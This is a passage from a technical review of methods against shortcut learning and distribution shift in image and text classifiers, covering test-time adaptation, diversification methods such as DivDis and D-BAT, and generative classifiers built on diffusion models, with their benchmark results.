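| TPT | Words added to the class names | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| TPS | A small correction for each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
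| OnZeta | Class frequencies estimated from earlier images | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| ZERO | A vote over altered copies of the image | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |

No method was best on all three kinds of shift. Tent helped much less than in its original experiments. One likely reason is that CLIP's transformer normalises each image separately, so there are no batch statistics for Tent to recompute.

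The researchers varied one component at a time to find the source of the gains. TPT and TPS make many altered copies of an image, keep those with confident predictions and adjust a few parameters to lower the prediction entropy. With a single adjustment step, using more copies raised TPT's accuracy by 3.8 points and TPS's by 7.5, and keeping only the confident copies raised them by about 3.0 and 7.8 points. Taking 20 steps instead of one added 4.1 points for TPT but less than 0.8 for TPS.

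Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence available at test time matters more than heavy optimisation. The TPS results clearly support this. For TPT, however, extra steps helped about as much as extra copies, although they took 15 times as long. ZERO's results also support the conclusion, because it beat TPT on the natural shifts by using altered copies without adjusting any parameters.

The researchers also needed a reliable way to tell which predictions to trust. Across batches, accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 with average entropy and 0.92 with the highest class probability. But confidence becomes unreliable once errors start to accumulate. TPT normally resets its parameters after every image. Without resets, its accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

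Some of the improvement from TPS has little to do with robustness. TPS raised accuracy by 3.6 points on ordinary ImageNet images and by 3.2 on ImageNetV2, no more than one would expect from a better classifier. It gained more on ImageNet-A (10.6 points) and ImageNet-R (5.3 points) than on ordinary images, so it may provide some effective robustness there.

### When two features fit perfectly

All of these methods refine a single initial classifier, which helps little if that classifier makes confident predictions from the wrong feature. The problem is hardest when the spurious feature and the core feature indicate the same label on every training image, because no labelled example then shows which one determines the label.

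The company Aligned AI built the Happy Faces benchmark for this case and introduced it in the forum post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled set, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always have "SAD", so it is impossible to tell from this set whether the labels refer to the expression or to the word. The unlabelled set also includes smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of these conflicting images.

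An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then choose between them by labelling a conflicting image. Aligned AI calls this skill concept extrapolation, meaning the extension of a concept from a narrow training situation to a wider one. The test images contain all four combinations equally often, and the benchmark has two scores:

- **The lowest sufficient mix rate** is the smallest share of conflicting images at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy.
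- **The average performance** covers mix rates from 0% to 30%, with 1 as a perfect score.

A score of 0.75 means very little, because two copies of a perfect word classifier would achieve it by being right about every word and half of the expressions. Aligned AI's own method reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the whole range.

One commenter on the post argued that this is a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and find the two that match the labelled images. There are two ways to assign the other two clusters to the labels, which gives the two classifiers. This is the cluster assumption again, but the algorithm keeps both possible boundaries instead of choosing one.

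### Independent heads and disagreeing networks

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that learns several classifiers at once. They are heads, or separate last layers, on a shared network. In the first stage, training solves

minimise Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

CE is the cross-entropy on the labelled images, so every head has to fit them. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images:

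MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of labels a and b, and p(a, b) is how often one head predicts a while the other predicts b. MI is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. A head that labels every image "happy" would also have zero MI with every other head, so the last term penalises any difference between how often a head predicts each label and an expected frequency p(y), usually taken from the training set.

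In the second stage, someone labels the few unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and the head with the highest accuracy on them becomes the classifier. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels to choose between two heads.

They chose independence because disagreement alone doesn't guarantee different features. A head that reverses every prediction of another disagrees with it completely but uses exactly the same information. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) chose disagreement anyway in *Agree to Disagree*, where they call their method D-BAT. It trains one network with ERM, then trains another to fit the labelled data while minimising, on each unlabelled image,

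−log [p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for labels 0 and 1. The bracket is the probability that the networks disagree if each draws its label at random.

Pagliardini and colleagues give a worst-case argument for training the networks to disagree. They assume that some correct rule fits both the training data and the new data. The first network's unknown error on the new data is then at most its largest possible disagreement, on that data, with any rule that fits the training data. Searching for the rule that disagrees most gives an estimate of this bound and another candidate classifier. They train the networks one after the other because they found that training both at once was unstable.

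The two penalties have different optima. Suppose one classifier relies on the expression and the other on the word, both are 99% confident, and the two labels are equally common. This is the pair that the algorithm should find. Its penalty depends on the mix rate:

| Mix rate | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.53 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.97 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.02 |

DivDis gives the correct pair the lowest possible penalty only when half of the unlabelled images are conflicting, while D-BAT does so only when all of them are. At other mix rates, each method can lower its penalty by making the classifiers disagree about something irrelevant. This is consistent with the Happy Faces post, which reports that DivDis tends to work best near a mix rate of 50%.

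### Results with perfectly correlated training data

Lee and colleagues removed every Waterbirds training image with a bird on the wrong background, so that bird type and background were perfectly correlated. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose between the two networks raised the ensemble's accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the DivDis heads to differ. With four labels from the new distribution, DivDis also outperformed last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

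These conditions suited the method, because the unlabelled images came from the Waterbirds validation set, which has a mix rate of 50%.

DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, a realistic domain shift. Using unlabelled slides from a new hospital, it reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. On the original CelebA, where the correlation is imperfect, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%, while Just Train Twice scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them.

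Daniels and colleagues compared the methods at several mix rates on six data sets, including perfectly correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as expected from their penalties. Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, trains the heads to disagree only on the images where they already disagree most. The developer must specify a minimum share of conflicting images. With a minimum of 10%, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10% but became less accurate as the mix rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it was best at mix rates of 50% or more and did poorly below that.

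ACE therefore still depends on a guess about the unlabelled data. The researchers suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out images gets clearly worse, but they used the true mix rates to choose their threshold for "clearly". Several of them work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the study. The six data sets do not include Happy Faces.

### How much depends on the unlabelled data and the network

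*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why DivDis and D-BAT succeed. The researchers paired handwritten digits with pictures of cars and trucks, always matching a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck in the training data. They varied the mix rate of the unlabelled pairs and found that each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the rate moved away from the best one for that method. Adding classifiers or changing the penalty weight did not make up for the loss.

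The choice of architecture and pretraining mattered almost as much. On perfectly correlated Waterbirds and on Office-Home, replacing the best combination with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The ranking of combinations differed between the two data sets, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict it. With the second-best combination on Waterbirds, increasing the number of DivDis heads from two to five changed worst-group accuracy only from 49% to 48%.

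Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee an accurate classifier. For 1,000 unlabelled images with two possible labels, there can be 1,999 classifiers that all fit the training data, and of which every pair agrees on at most half of the unlabelled images, without any of them labelling more than half of those images correctly. A flexible network can represent almost any labelling of the new images. Since two heads are often enough in practice to find an accurate classifier, the network's inductive bias must favour features that people recognise.

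An experiment with D-BAT shows how the network and the unlabelled data interact. The researchers kept the training images fixed and built two unlabelled sets. In each set, they reversed the correlation between the correct label and the rule that one type of network tends to learn, and removed it for the rule that the other type tends to learn.

| Network | Its own preferred rule reversed | The other network's preferred rule reversed |
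|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 89.2% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.0% | 56.7% |

D-BAT succeeds when the first classifier is wrong about every unlabelled image, because disagreeing with it everywhere then gives the right answer. Whether this happens depends on which rule the network learns first. Without labels, a developer can't check whether the first classifier is wrong about all the images, so a good result with one network and one unlabelled set is weak evidence that D-BAT will work with another.

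### Very few images from the new distribution

DivDis and D-BAT need enough unlabelled images to show how the features combine. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, address the case where only a few dozen are available. Their method combines ideas from group DRO and adversarial training:

1. Train a network on the labelled images and keep its features z(x).
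2. Draw ten random subsets of the labelled images, each a fifth of the full size, and train a linear classifier on the features of each.
3. Label every new image with a weighted mixture of the ten classifiers' probabilities.
4. Train a final classifier on these provisional labels, against the worst mixture and the worst small change to the features.

If pₖ is the k-th classifier's prediction and βₖ its weight, the objective is

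minimise over θ: max over β of average over x′ of [ max over ‖z′ − z(x′)‖ ≤ ε₁ of loss(f(z′), Σ βₖpₖ(y|x′)) ]

The weights must stay within a distance ε₂ of equal weighting. The limit ε₁ allows for the chance that a few images represent the new distribution badly.

For Waterbirds, the researchers removed all 56 images of waterbirds on land from the labelled set and used them as the unlabelled images. They did the same with the smallest group in CelebA (1,387 images) and in Coloured MNIST. The table shows accuracy on new images from the removed group in each dataset.

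| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN (feature matching) | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO without the new images | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| New method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| New method, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO with the new images and their labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, and most of them remain when the researchers tune without labels from the new distribution. But these tests are easier than they look, because each target is a single group and a group contains only one class. A classifier that labelled every image "waterbird" would score 100% on the Waterbirds target. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, also requires good results on the other three groups.

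It is also unclear how much the ten subsets contribute. A random fifth of the labelled Waterbirds images usually contains about 31 to 43 landbirds on water, so the ten classifiers probably treat the background similarly.

The digit experiments give better evidence, because all ten classes appear in the new data. A network trained on house numbers had an accuracy of 59.6% on MNIST. With ten unlabelled MNIST images per class, the new method raised this to 87.0%, compared with 66.8% for STAR, the best of seven existing adaptation methods. Kim and colleagues chose the settings using ten labelled images per class, the same number as the unlabelled images. When they combined their method with STAR and tuned the combination without those labels, accuracy was 85.1%.

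## Classifying with a model of the images in each class

All the objectives so far train discriminative classifiers, which learn to tell the classes apart. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, and gives a new image the label under which it is most probable. It needs no group labels, list of domains or images from the new distribution. Its training loss covers the whole image, so most of the loss remains if the model learns only the background.

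### From class densities to a label

A generative classifier estimates the density of images within each class, p(x|y), and combines it with the class frequency p(y) using Bayes' rule. It predicts the label with the highest log p(x|y) + log p(y), since the denominator p(x) is the same for every label. Training minimises the average of −log p(x|y) instead of the cross-entropy −log p(y|x).

Suppose bird and background are independent within each class of Waterbirds. Land appears behind 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds, so a land background adds log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 to the score for "landbird". If the bird in a minority image, a waterbird on land, is 100 times as likely among waterbirds as among landbirds, it adds log 100 = 4.6 to the score for "waterbird", and the classifier labels the image correctly. The background adds 2.9 however many pixels it covers, provided the densities are accurate.

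Even with accurate densities, a generative classifier still uses the shortcut. By Bayes' rule, a classifier with the exact p(x|y) makes the same predictions as ERM with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. In the cow-and-camel example, it would use both cues and be right half the time after the shift. On Coloured MNIST, it would classify by colour and score 10%. A generative classifier can therefore do better only because the two kinds of training produce different classifiers from limited data, or because the errors in its density model happen to help.

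The density model also has little reason to pay attention to the label. The two losses are related by

−log p(x|y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x) + log p(y)

With two equally common classes, knowing the label can lower the average loss on an image by at most log 2, or about 0.69, while the total loss on a photograph is many thousands. A model can therefore get very close to the lowest possible loss and still nearly ignore the label. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, give this as a possible reason for the poor accuracy of some generative classifiers.

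### From discriminant analysis to diffusion models

Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936, models each class as a normal distribution. The classes have different means, μ₊ and μ₋, but share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. For two equally common classes, the resulting classifier is linear, with weights

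w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A feature gets a large weight if its class averages are far apart compared with its variation within each class. Naive Bayes, another early generative classifier, treats the features as independent within each class. In 2001 Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan showed that it needs less data than its discriminative counterpart. Both methods are very poor models of the pixels in a photograph.

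Energy-based classifiers, which Will Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2020, get a density out of an ordinary network. Adding the same constant to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy training never uses the overall level of the scores. An energy-based classifier uses that level to represent how probable the image is:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Here f_y(x) is the score for class y. The constant Z is a sum over every possible image and label, which is too large to compute, so training has to approximate its effect. Other researchers built generative classifiers from normalising flows and from variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. Diffusion models then made it possible to model detailed photographs well.

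### Choosing the label that best predicts the noise

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed how to classify with a diffusion model without any further training. The model must be conditional, meaning that it predicts the noise in an image from the noisy image and a label. Their procedure, Diffusion Classifier, has five steps:

1. Pick a noise level t and a random noise image ε, and compute the noisy image xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε. The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises from 1 to 1,000.
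2. Run the network on xₜ once for each candidate label y to get a prediction ε̂(xₜ, y) of the noise.
3. Record the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, y)‖² for each label.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and other noise, and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

Suppose each image is a single number, always +1 in class A and −1 in class B. With noise of 0.4 and aₜ = 0.5, an image from class A becomes 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.4 = 0.99. Given label A, a perfect network subtracts the part due to the +1 and recovers the noise exactly, so its squared error is 0. Given label B, it subtracts the part due to a −1 instead and predicts noise of 2.4, so its squared error is 4.

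The procedure approximates Bayes' rule for equally common classes because diffusion training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. After some simplification, this gives

log p(x|y) ≈ −(average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, y)‖²) + constant

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) leave out the minus sign in their version of the formula, but they choose the label with the lowest error, so the slip doesn't affect their results. The formula is also only a rough approximation, because the true bound weights the noise levels unequally. Those weights give a better estimate of the likelihood, but when Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used them, ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.5% to 71.6%.

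The errors vary far more with the random noise than with the label. The researchers therefore used the same noise for every label, which cancels most of this variation when the errors are compared. For a picture of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error under each breed name varied widely between noise samples, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier.

With a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, the method reached 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, between a ResNet-101 (77.7%) and a vision transformer (81.2%). On ImageNet-A it scored 30.2%, compared with 4.7% for the ResNet-101 and 20.8% for the vision transformer, and its effective robustness was between 15 and 25 points. It had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do better on ImageNet-A simply because it makes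 different mistakes from the ResNet-50 used to choose the images.

### Results on five benchmarks

Li, Kumar and Pathak studied the same question on data sets with known spurious features or changes of domain. Four of their five benchmarks (Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW) contain images. The fifth, CivilComments, contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and its spurious feature is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women. They trained a diffusion model on each image data set. For the comments, they used an autoregressive transformer, which predicts a text one piece at a time, and put the label before each comment.

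The discriminative baselines were ERM, Just Train Twice, class balancing, and Learning from Failure, which trains one network to be biased and uses it to decide which examples a second network should focus on. The researchers chose all settings by ID validation accuracy, averaged over the classes, without using group information or shifted data. This tuning is stricter than in many published results and closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect.

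The table gives worst-group accuracy under "shifted" (worst-region accuracy on FMoW), except on Camelyon17, where it is accuracy at the new hospital.

| Data set | ERM, ID | ERM, shifted | Best other baseline, shifted | Generative, ID | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
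| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA it beat ERM by 19 points but class balancing by only half a point, and class balancing had the higher ID accuracy (94.1%). On CivilComments its worst-group accuracy was eight points higher than ERM's, but its average accuracy was eleven points lower.

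Plotting ID against OOD accuracy for many training runs distinguishes OOD gains that accompany higher ID accuracy from effective robustness, which is higher OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative and discriminative models lie on the same line, with the generative models higher on both measures. The 47-point gain on Waterbirds in the table is therefore not effective robustness. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative models do show effective robustness, because they do better on the worst group than discriminative models with the same ID accuracy. They may also show it on Camelyon17, but the results are noisy. The researchers found the same pattern on two further sets of photographs, Living-17 and Entity-30, where the test images show different subtypes of each class from the training images. The effect was much stronger on Entity-30.

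### How fair the comparison was

All the networks in the table started from random weights, so differences in pretraining can't affect the comparison, but the baselines are very weak. A ResNet has to learn what a bird looks like from fewer than 5,000 images, and ERM reaches 32.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 60% to 75% for the pretrained networks described earlier. The generative classifier's 79.4% is therefore not directly comparable with those figures or with the 92.9% from last-layer retraining.

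The researchers fine-tuned one ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA. It did better than the ResNets trained from scratch, but had lower worst-group accuracy than the generative classifier at the same ID accuracy. They did not run this comparison on Waterbirds, where pretraining on photographs of birds should matter most.

Only the diffusion models were trained from scratch. They work on compressed images, which Li, Kumar and Pathak produced with an encoder that other researchers had already trained on other images. The encoder reduces each image of 256 × 256 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 cells with four numbers each. To test whether the earlier training mattered, Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced the encoder with principal component analysis, a simple linear compression, fitted to the patches of each training set. The shifted accuracy rose on Camelyon17 from 90.8% to 93.8% and fell on Waterbirds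 from 79.4% to 61.7%.

They conclude that the pretrained encoder has no consistent effect, since it helped on only one of the three data sets they tried. But the drop on Waterbirds is large. About 18 of the 47 points gained over ERM disappear with the pretrained encoder, leaving 29.

### Three possible explanations

Li, Kumar and Pathak's explanation is that a generative classifier keeps learning from the majority images, while a discriminative one almost stops once it can use the shortcut to classify them confidently. The generative loss on an image can always fall further, because there is always more detail to predict.

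To check this, they measured the average size of the gradient for individual comments in CivilComments, with toxic comments that mention Black people as the minority. In the discriminative network, the gradient for majority comments soon vanished, while the gradient for minority comments started high and later decayed. In the generative network, the two stayed similar and grew slightly. This fits the explanation, but a large gradient shows only that the network is still learning something from each comment, which could be phrasing unrelated to toxicity.

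The generative classifier's advantage seems to depend on predicting the text from the label, not just on the features learned by modelling the text. The researchers tested this with the same transformer by moving the label from the front of the comment to the end, so that the network learns p(x) from the text and p(y|x) from the final prediction. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, almost the same as with label prediction alone (35.7%) and far below the generative classifier's 61.4%. Both networks model the same joint distribution, since p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y), so the order matters only because training is imperfect. A label at the end is involved in only one prediction, for which a shortcut may be enough, whereas a label in front can affect the predicted probability of every word.

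The remaining possible explanation was model size, since the diffusion model has 395 million weights and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-101 or ResNet-152 made no difference on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, the ResNet-101 helped, but the ResNet-152 gave no further improvement. Even a ResNet-152 has only about 60 million weights, so no image experiment compared the two kinds of model at the same size. The text experiments are more convincing on this point, because the generative model in the main comparison was the smaller one (42 million weights against 67 million). Larger generative models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a small one did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

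A generative classifier can be accurate without producing good pictures, because only its ranking of the labels matters. On CelebA, one reached 90% class-balanced accuracy while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. The pictures are still useful for inspecting the model. Those generated from the same starting noise at successive stages of training increasingly showed blond men, the rarest group in the data, which suggests that the model was separating hair colour from gender.

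### Discriminant analysis on a shortcut

The researchers also compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of input:

- The core feature is normally distributed around y with standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut is By with probability 0.9 and −By otherwise.
- The remaining inputs are normal noise, independent of the label.

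With B = 1 and unlimited data, one can work out the weights by hand. The core feature averages +1 and −1 in the two classes and has variance σ². The shortcut averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 and −0.8, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The two are independent within each class, so discriminant analysis gives each a weight proportional to its average divided by its variance. The shortcut's weight relative to the core feature's is

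(0.8 / 0.36) / (1 / σ²) = 2.22σ²

The ratio is 0.05 for σ = 0.15 and 0.8 for σ = 0.6. At σ = 0.6, a minority example's score towards the correct class has a mean of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the classifier gets Φ(−0.33) = 37% of minority examples wrong.

Logistic regression with unlimited data finds the most accurate rule possible. A shortcut that is right nine times out of ten contributes log 9 to the log-odds, and the core feature x contributes 2x/σ², so the shortcut's weight is 1.10σ² times the core feature's.

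| σ | Classifier | Weight of shortcut relative to core | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Discriminant analysis | 0.05 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.15 | Logistic regression | 0.02 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.6 | Discriminant analysis | 0.80 | 37% | 3.8% |
| 0.6 | Logistic regression | 0.40 | 16% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | Core feature only | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

With unlimited data, the generative method is never better in this example, and it is clearly worse when the core feature is noisy. It models the shortcut as normally distributed, although the shortcut takes only two values, and so gives it twice the weight it should have.

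At σ = 0.15, discriminant analysis has an advantage only when data are scarce. In an experiment with 1,024 noise inputs, it put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until there were thousands, because of the maximum-margin bias described earlier. When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised σ to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the minority group. They describe its bias as a preference for features that predict the label consistently. This helps when the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut, which is usually assumed but not always true of the data.

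### Phase diagrams

The researchers trained both methods on 32 examples while varying the shortcut's size B and the variance of the noise. For each combination, they mapped which method had the higher ID accuracy and which had the higher accuracy under the shift.

| Better ID | Better after the shift | Where it happens | Benchmarks with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Generative | Strong noise | Waterbirds, FMoW |
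| Discriminative | Discriminative | Weak noise | None of the five |
| Discriminative | Generative | Moderate noise and a fairly strong shortcut | CelebA, CivilComments |
| Generative | Discriminative | Almost nowhere | None of the five |

Camelyon17 falls near the border between the first and third rows. Strong noise favours discriminant analysis over logistic regression, because logistic regression then has more to memorise. A larger shortcut also favours discriminant analysis. Doubling B doubles the distance between the shortcut's averages but quadruples its variance. With enough data, discriminant analysis therefore halves the shortcut's weight, and the shortcut's influence stays the same, but a maximum-margin classifier relies more on a larger shortcut. As σ grows, discriminant analysis relies more on both the shortcut and the noise.

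The diagrams describe the benchmark results better than they predict them. Nobody knows how to measure B or the noise in a set of photographs, and the researchers placed each benchmark on the diagrams according to which classifier had won.

### Generative models that kept the shortcut

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) reported in *Chroma-VAE* that adding a generative model does not prevent shortcut learning. They tested variational autoencoders on Coloured MNIST and on CelebA portraits with an artificial shortcut, a small blue square added to 90% of the pictures of blond people. At test time, they put the square on the pictures of people who weren't blond.

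| Classifier | Coloured MNIST, colours reversed | CelebA, square reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.8% | 4.5% |
| Autoencoder and classifier trained together | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| Autoencoder first, then a classifier on its output | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| Generative classifier, p(x\|y) | Not reported | 4.0% |
| Chroma-VAE | 72.4% | 87.2% |

The two combinations of autoencoder and classifier aren't generative classifiers in the sense used here, since they learn p(y|x) directly. The classifier in the fourth row is generative, and it did no better. It also scored only 61.2% when the square was absent, compared with 90.9% for the ordinary network. An autoencoder is a much weaker model of faces than a diffusion model, so a poor fit to everything except the square could explain this.

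To reduce reliance on the shortcut, *Chroma-VAE* uses an autoencoder that compresses each image into a description with two parts. Both parts help to reconstruct the image, but only one feeds a classifier. That part picks up the shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the label well and takes little information to store. The researchers then discard the classifier and train a new one on the other part. On chest X-rays from two collections with different rates of pneumonia, this raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8% but lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues expect more difficulty with Waterbirds, because its shortcut, the whole background, takes a lot of information to describe.

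### Denoising or generative training

A diffusion classifier differs from a ResNet in its objective, and also in that it is trained entirely to remove noise from images. To separate these two differences, Chen and colleagues built a generative classifier from a visual autoregressive model. The model turns an image into a sequence of discrete codes, from a coarse version to a fine one, and learns to predict each stage from the earlier ones. Those predictions give the image's likelihood directly, without denoising.

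They tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. The ResNet-34 in the table is a convenient reference because it has about the same in-distribution accuracy as the two generative classifiers.

| Test images | ResNet-34 | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 90.0% | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 81.3% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 40.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
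| ObjectNet | 30.6% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 5.1% | 16.2% | 10.0% |

The diffusion classifier beat the ResNet on sketches and ImageNet-A, while the autoregressive classifier beat it only on ImageNet-A. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robustness to sketches probably comes from denoising rather than the generative objective. The shifted sets had only about ten images per class, so each accuracy is uncertain by up to three points, but the gap on sketches is much larger, at nearly 20 points.

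Fine-tuning also caused part of that gap. It trained the autoregressive classifier to give an image a higher likelihood under its own label and a lower one under others, which improved ordinary accuracy but reduced accuracy on sketches. Without this stage, the classifier scored 40.4% on sketches, still below the ResNet. The study did not test Li, Kumar and Pathak's main claim, because none of its test sets was built around a known spurious correlation. Their text classifier did better on the worst group without any denoising.

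Diffusion classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar images. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion match pictures to descriptions. Each did well on pictures it had generated itself and much worse on pictures from the other versions. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3, had the largest drop. It is the best of the three at generating complex scenes, yet its accuracy on existing benchmarks was 39%, compared with 43% for earlier versions. Using 5% of the target data to choose how to weight the noise levels recovered much of the loss, but this requires labelled examples from the new distribution.

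### Contrary results on text

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that comparing discriminant analysis with logistic regression mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the fitting method. Discriminant analysis has an exact formula that suits normally distributed data, while logistic regression finds its weights in many small steps and may stop at a poor solution.

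They repeated the experiment with two small neural networks trained by gradient descent: a discriminative network with 17,410 weights that learns p(y|x), and a generative network with 18,440 weights that learns p(x|y). The discriminative network had higher average and worst-group accuracy at every training-set size. Adding noise inputs reduced the generative network's accuracy almost to chance but barely affected the discriminative network's, the opposite of what Li, Kumar and Pathak found.

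Two differences may account for the reversal. Kasa and colleagues used at most 64 noise inputs, compared with more than 1,000 in the earlier experiment, so a discriminative network had far less to memorise. Their generative network also predicts each input with a single normal distribution, which can't describe the shortcut well because its values within a class form two clusters, with 90% of the examples in one and 10% in the other. The same error made discriminant analysis rely too heavily on the shortcut at σ = 0.6. The result may therefore be due more to the crude density model than to generative classification in general.

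Their experiments with language models don't have this limitation. In one, they rewrote film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones used Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones sounded like Shakespeare. When they tested the models on reviews with randomly assigned styles, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, a standard discriminative text model. Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%.

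They also used CivilComments, so their results can be compared directly with those of Li, Kumar and Pathak. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The first three columns are for models trained from scratch.

| Classifier | 3 million weights | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Label before the text (generative) | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
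| Label after the text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

Li, Kumar and Pathak found that putting the label before the text raised worst-group accuracy from 35% to 61%, but Kasa and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 17 to 26 points in the medium and large models. Both studies used the same data and nearly the same two designs, so the order of text and label can't by itself determine the outcome.

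The way each study selected its models is a plausible cause of the difference. Li, Kumar and Pathak selected for accuracy averaged over the two classes, while Kasa and colleagues selected for a score that weights each class by its frequency. Most comments are harmless. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had 88.6% accuracy and 0% on its worst group, as expected from a classifier that labels nearly every comment harmless. Li, Kumar and Pathak's model had a lower average accuracy, 79.8%, so it probably flagged many more comments as toxic, which would raise accuracy on groups of toxic comments. If so, part of its apparent robustness comes from the threshold used for flagging. Comparing the models at equal rates of flagging would settle this, but neither study reports such a comparison.

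The generative classifier also trails BERT by less as the models trained from scratch get larger, with the gap falling from 38 points to 16 and then to 5.5. Kasa and colleagues note that the two families differ in architecture. They say their results refute the idea that generative classifiers are automatically protected against shortcuts, but do not imply that generative classifiers are always worse.

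### The cost of classifying an image

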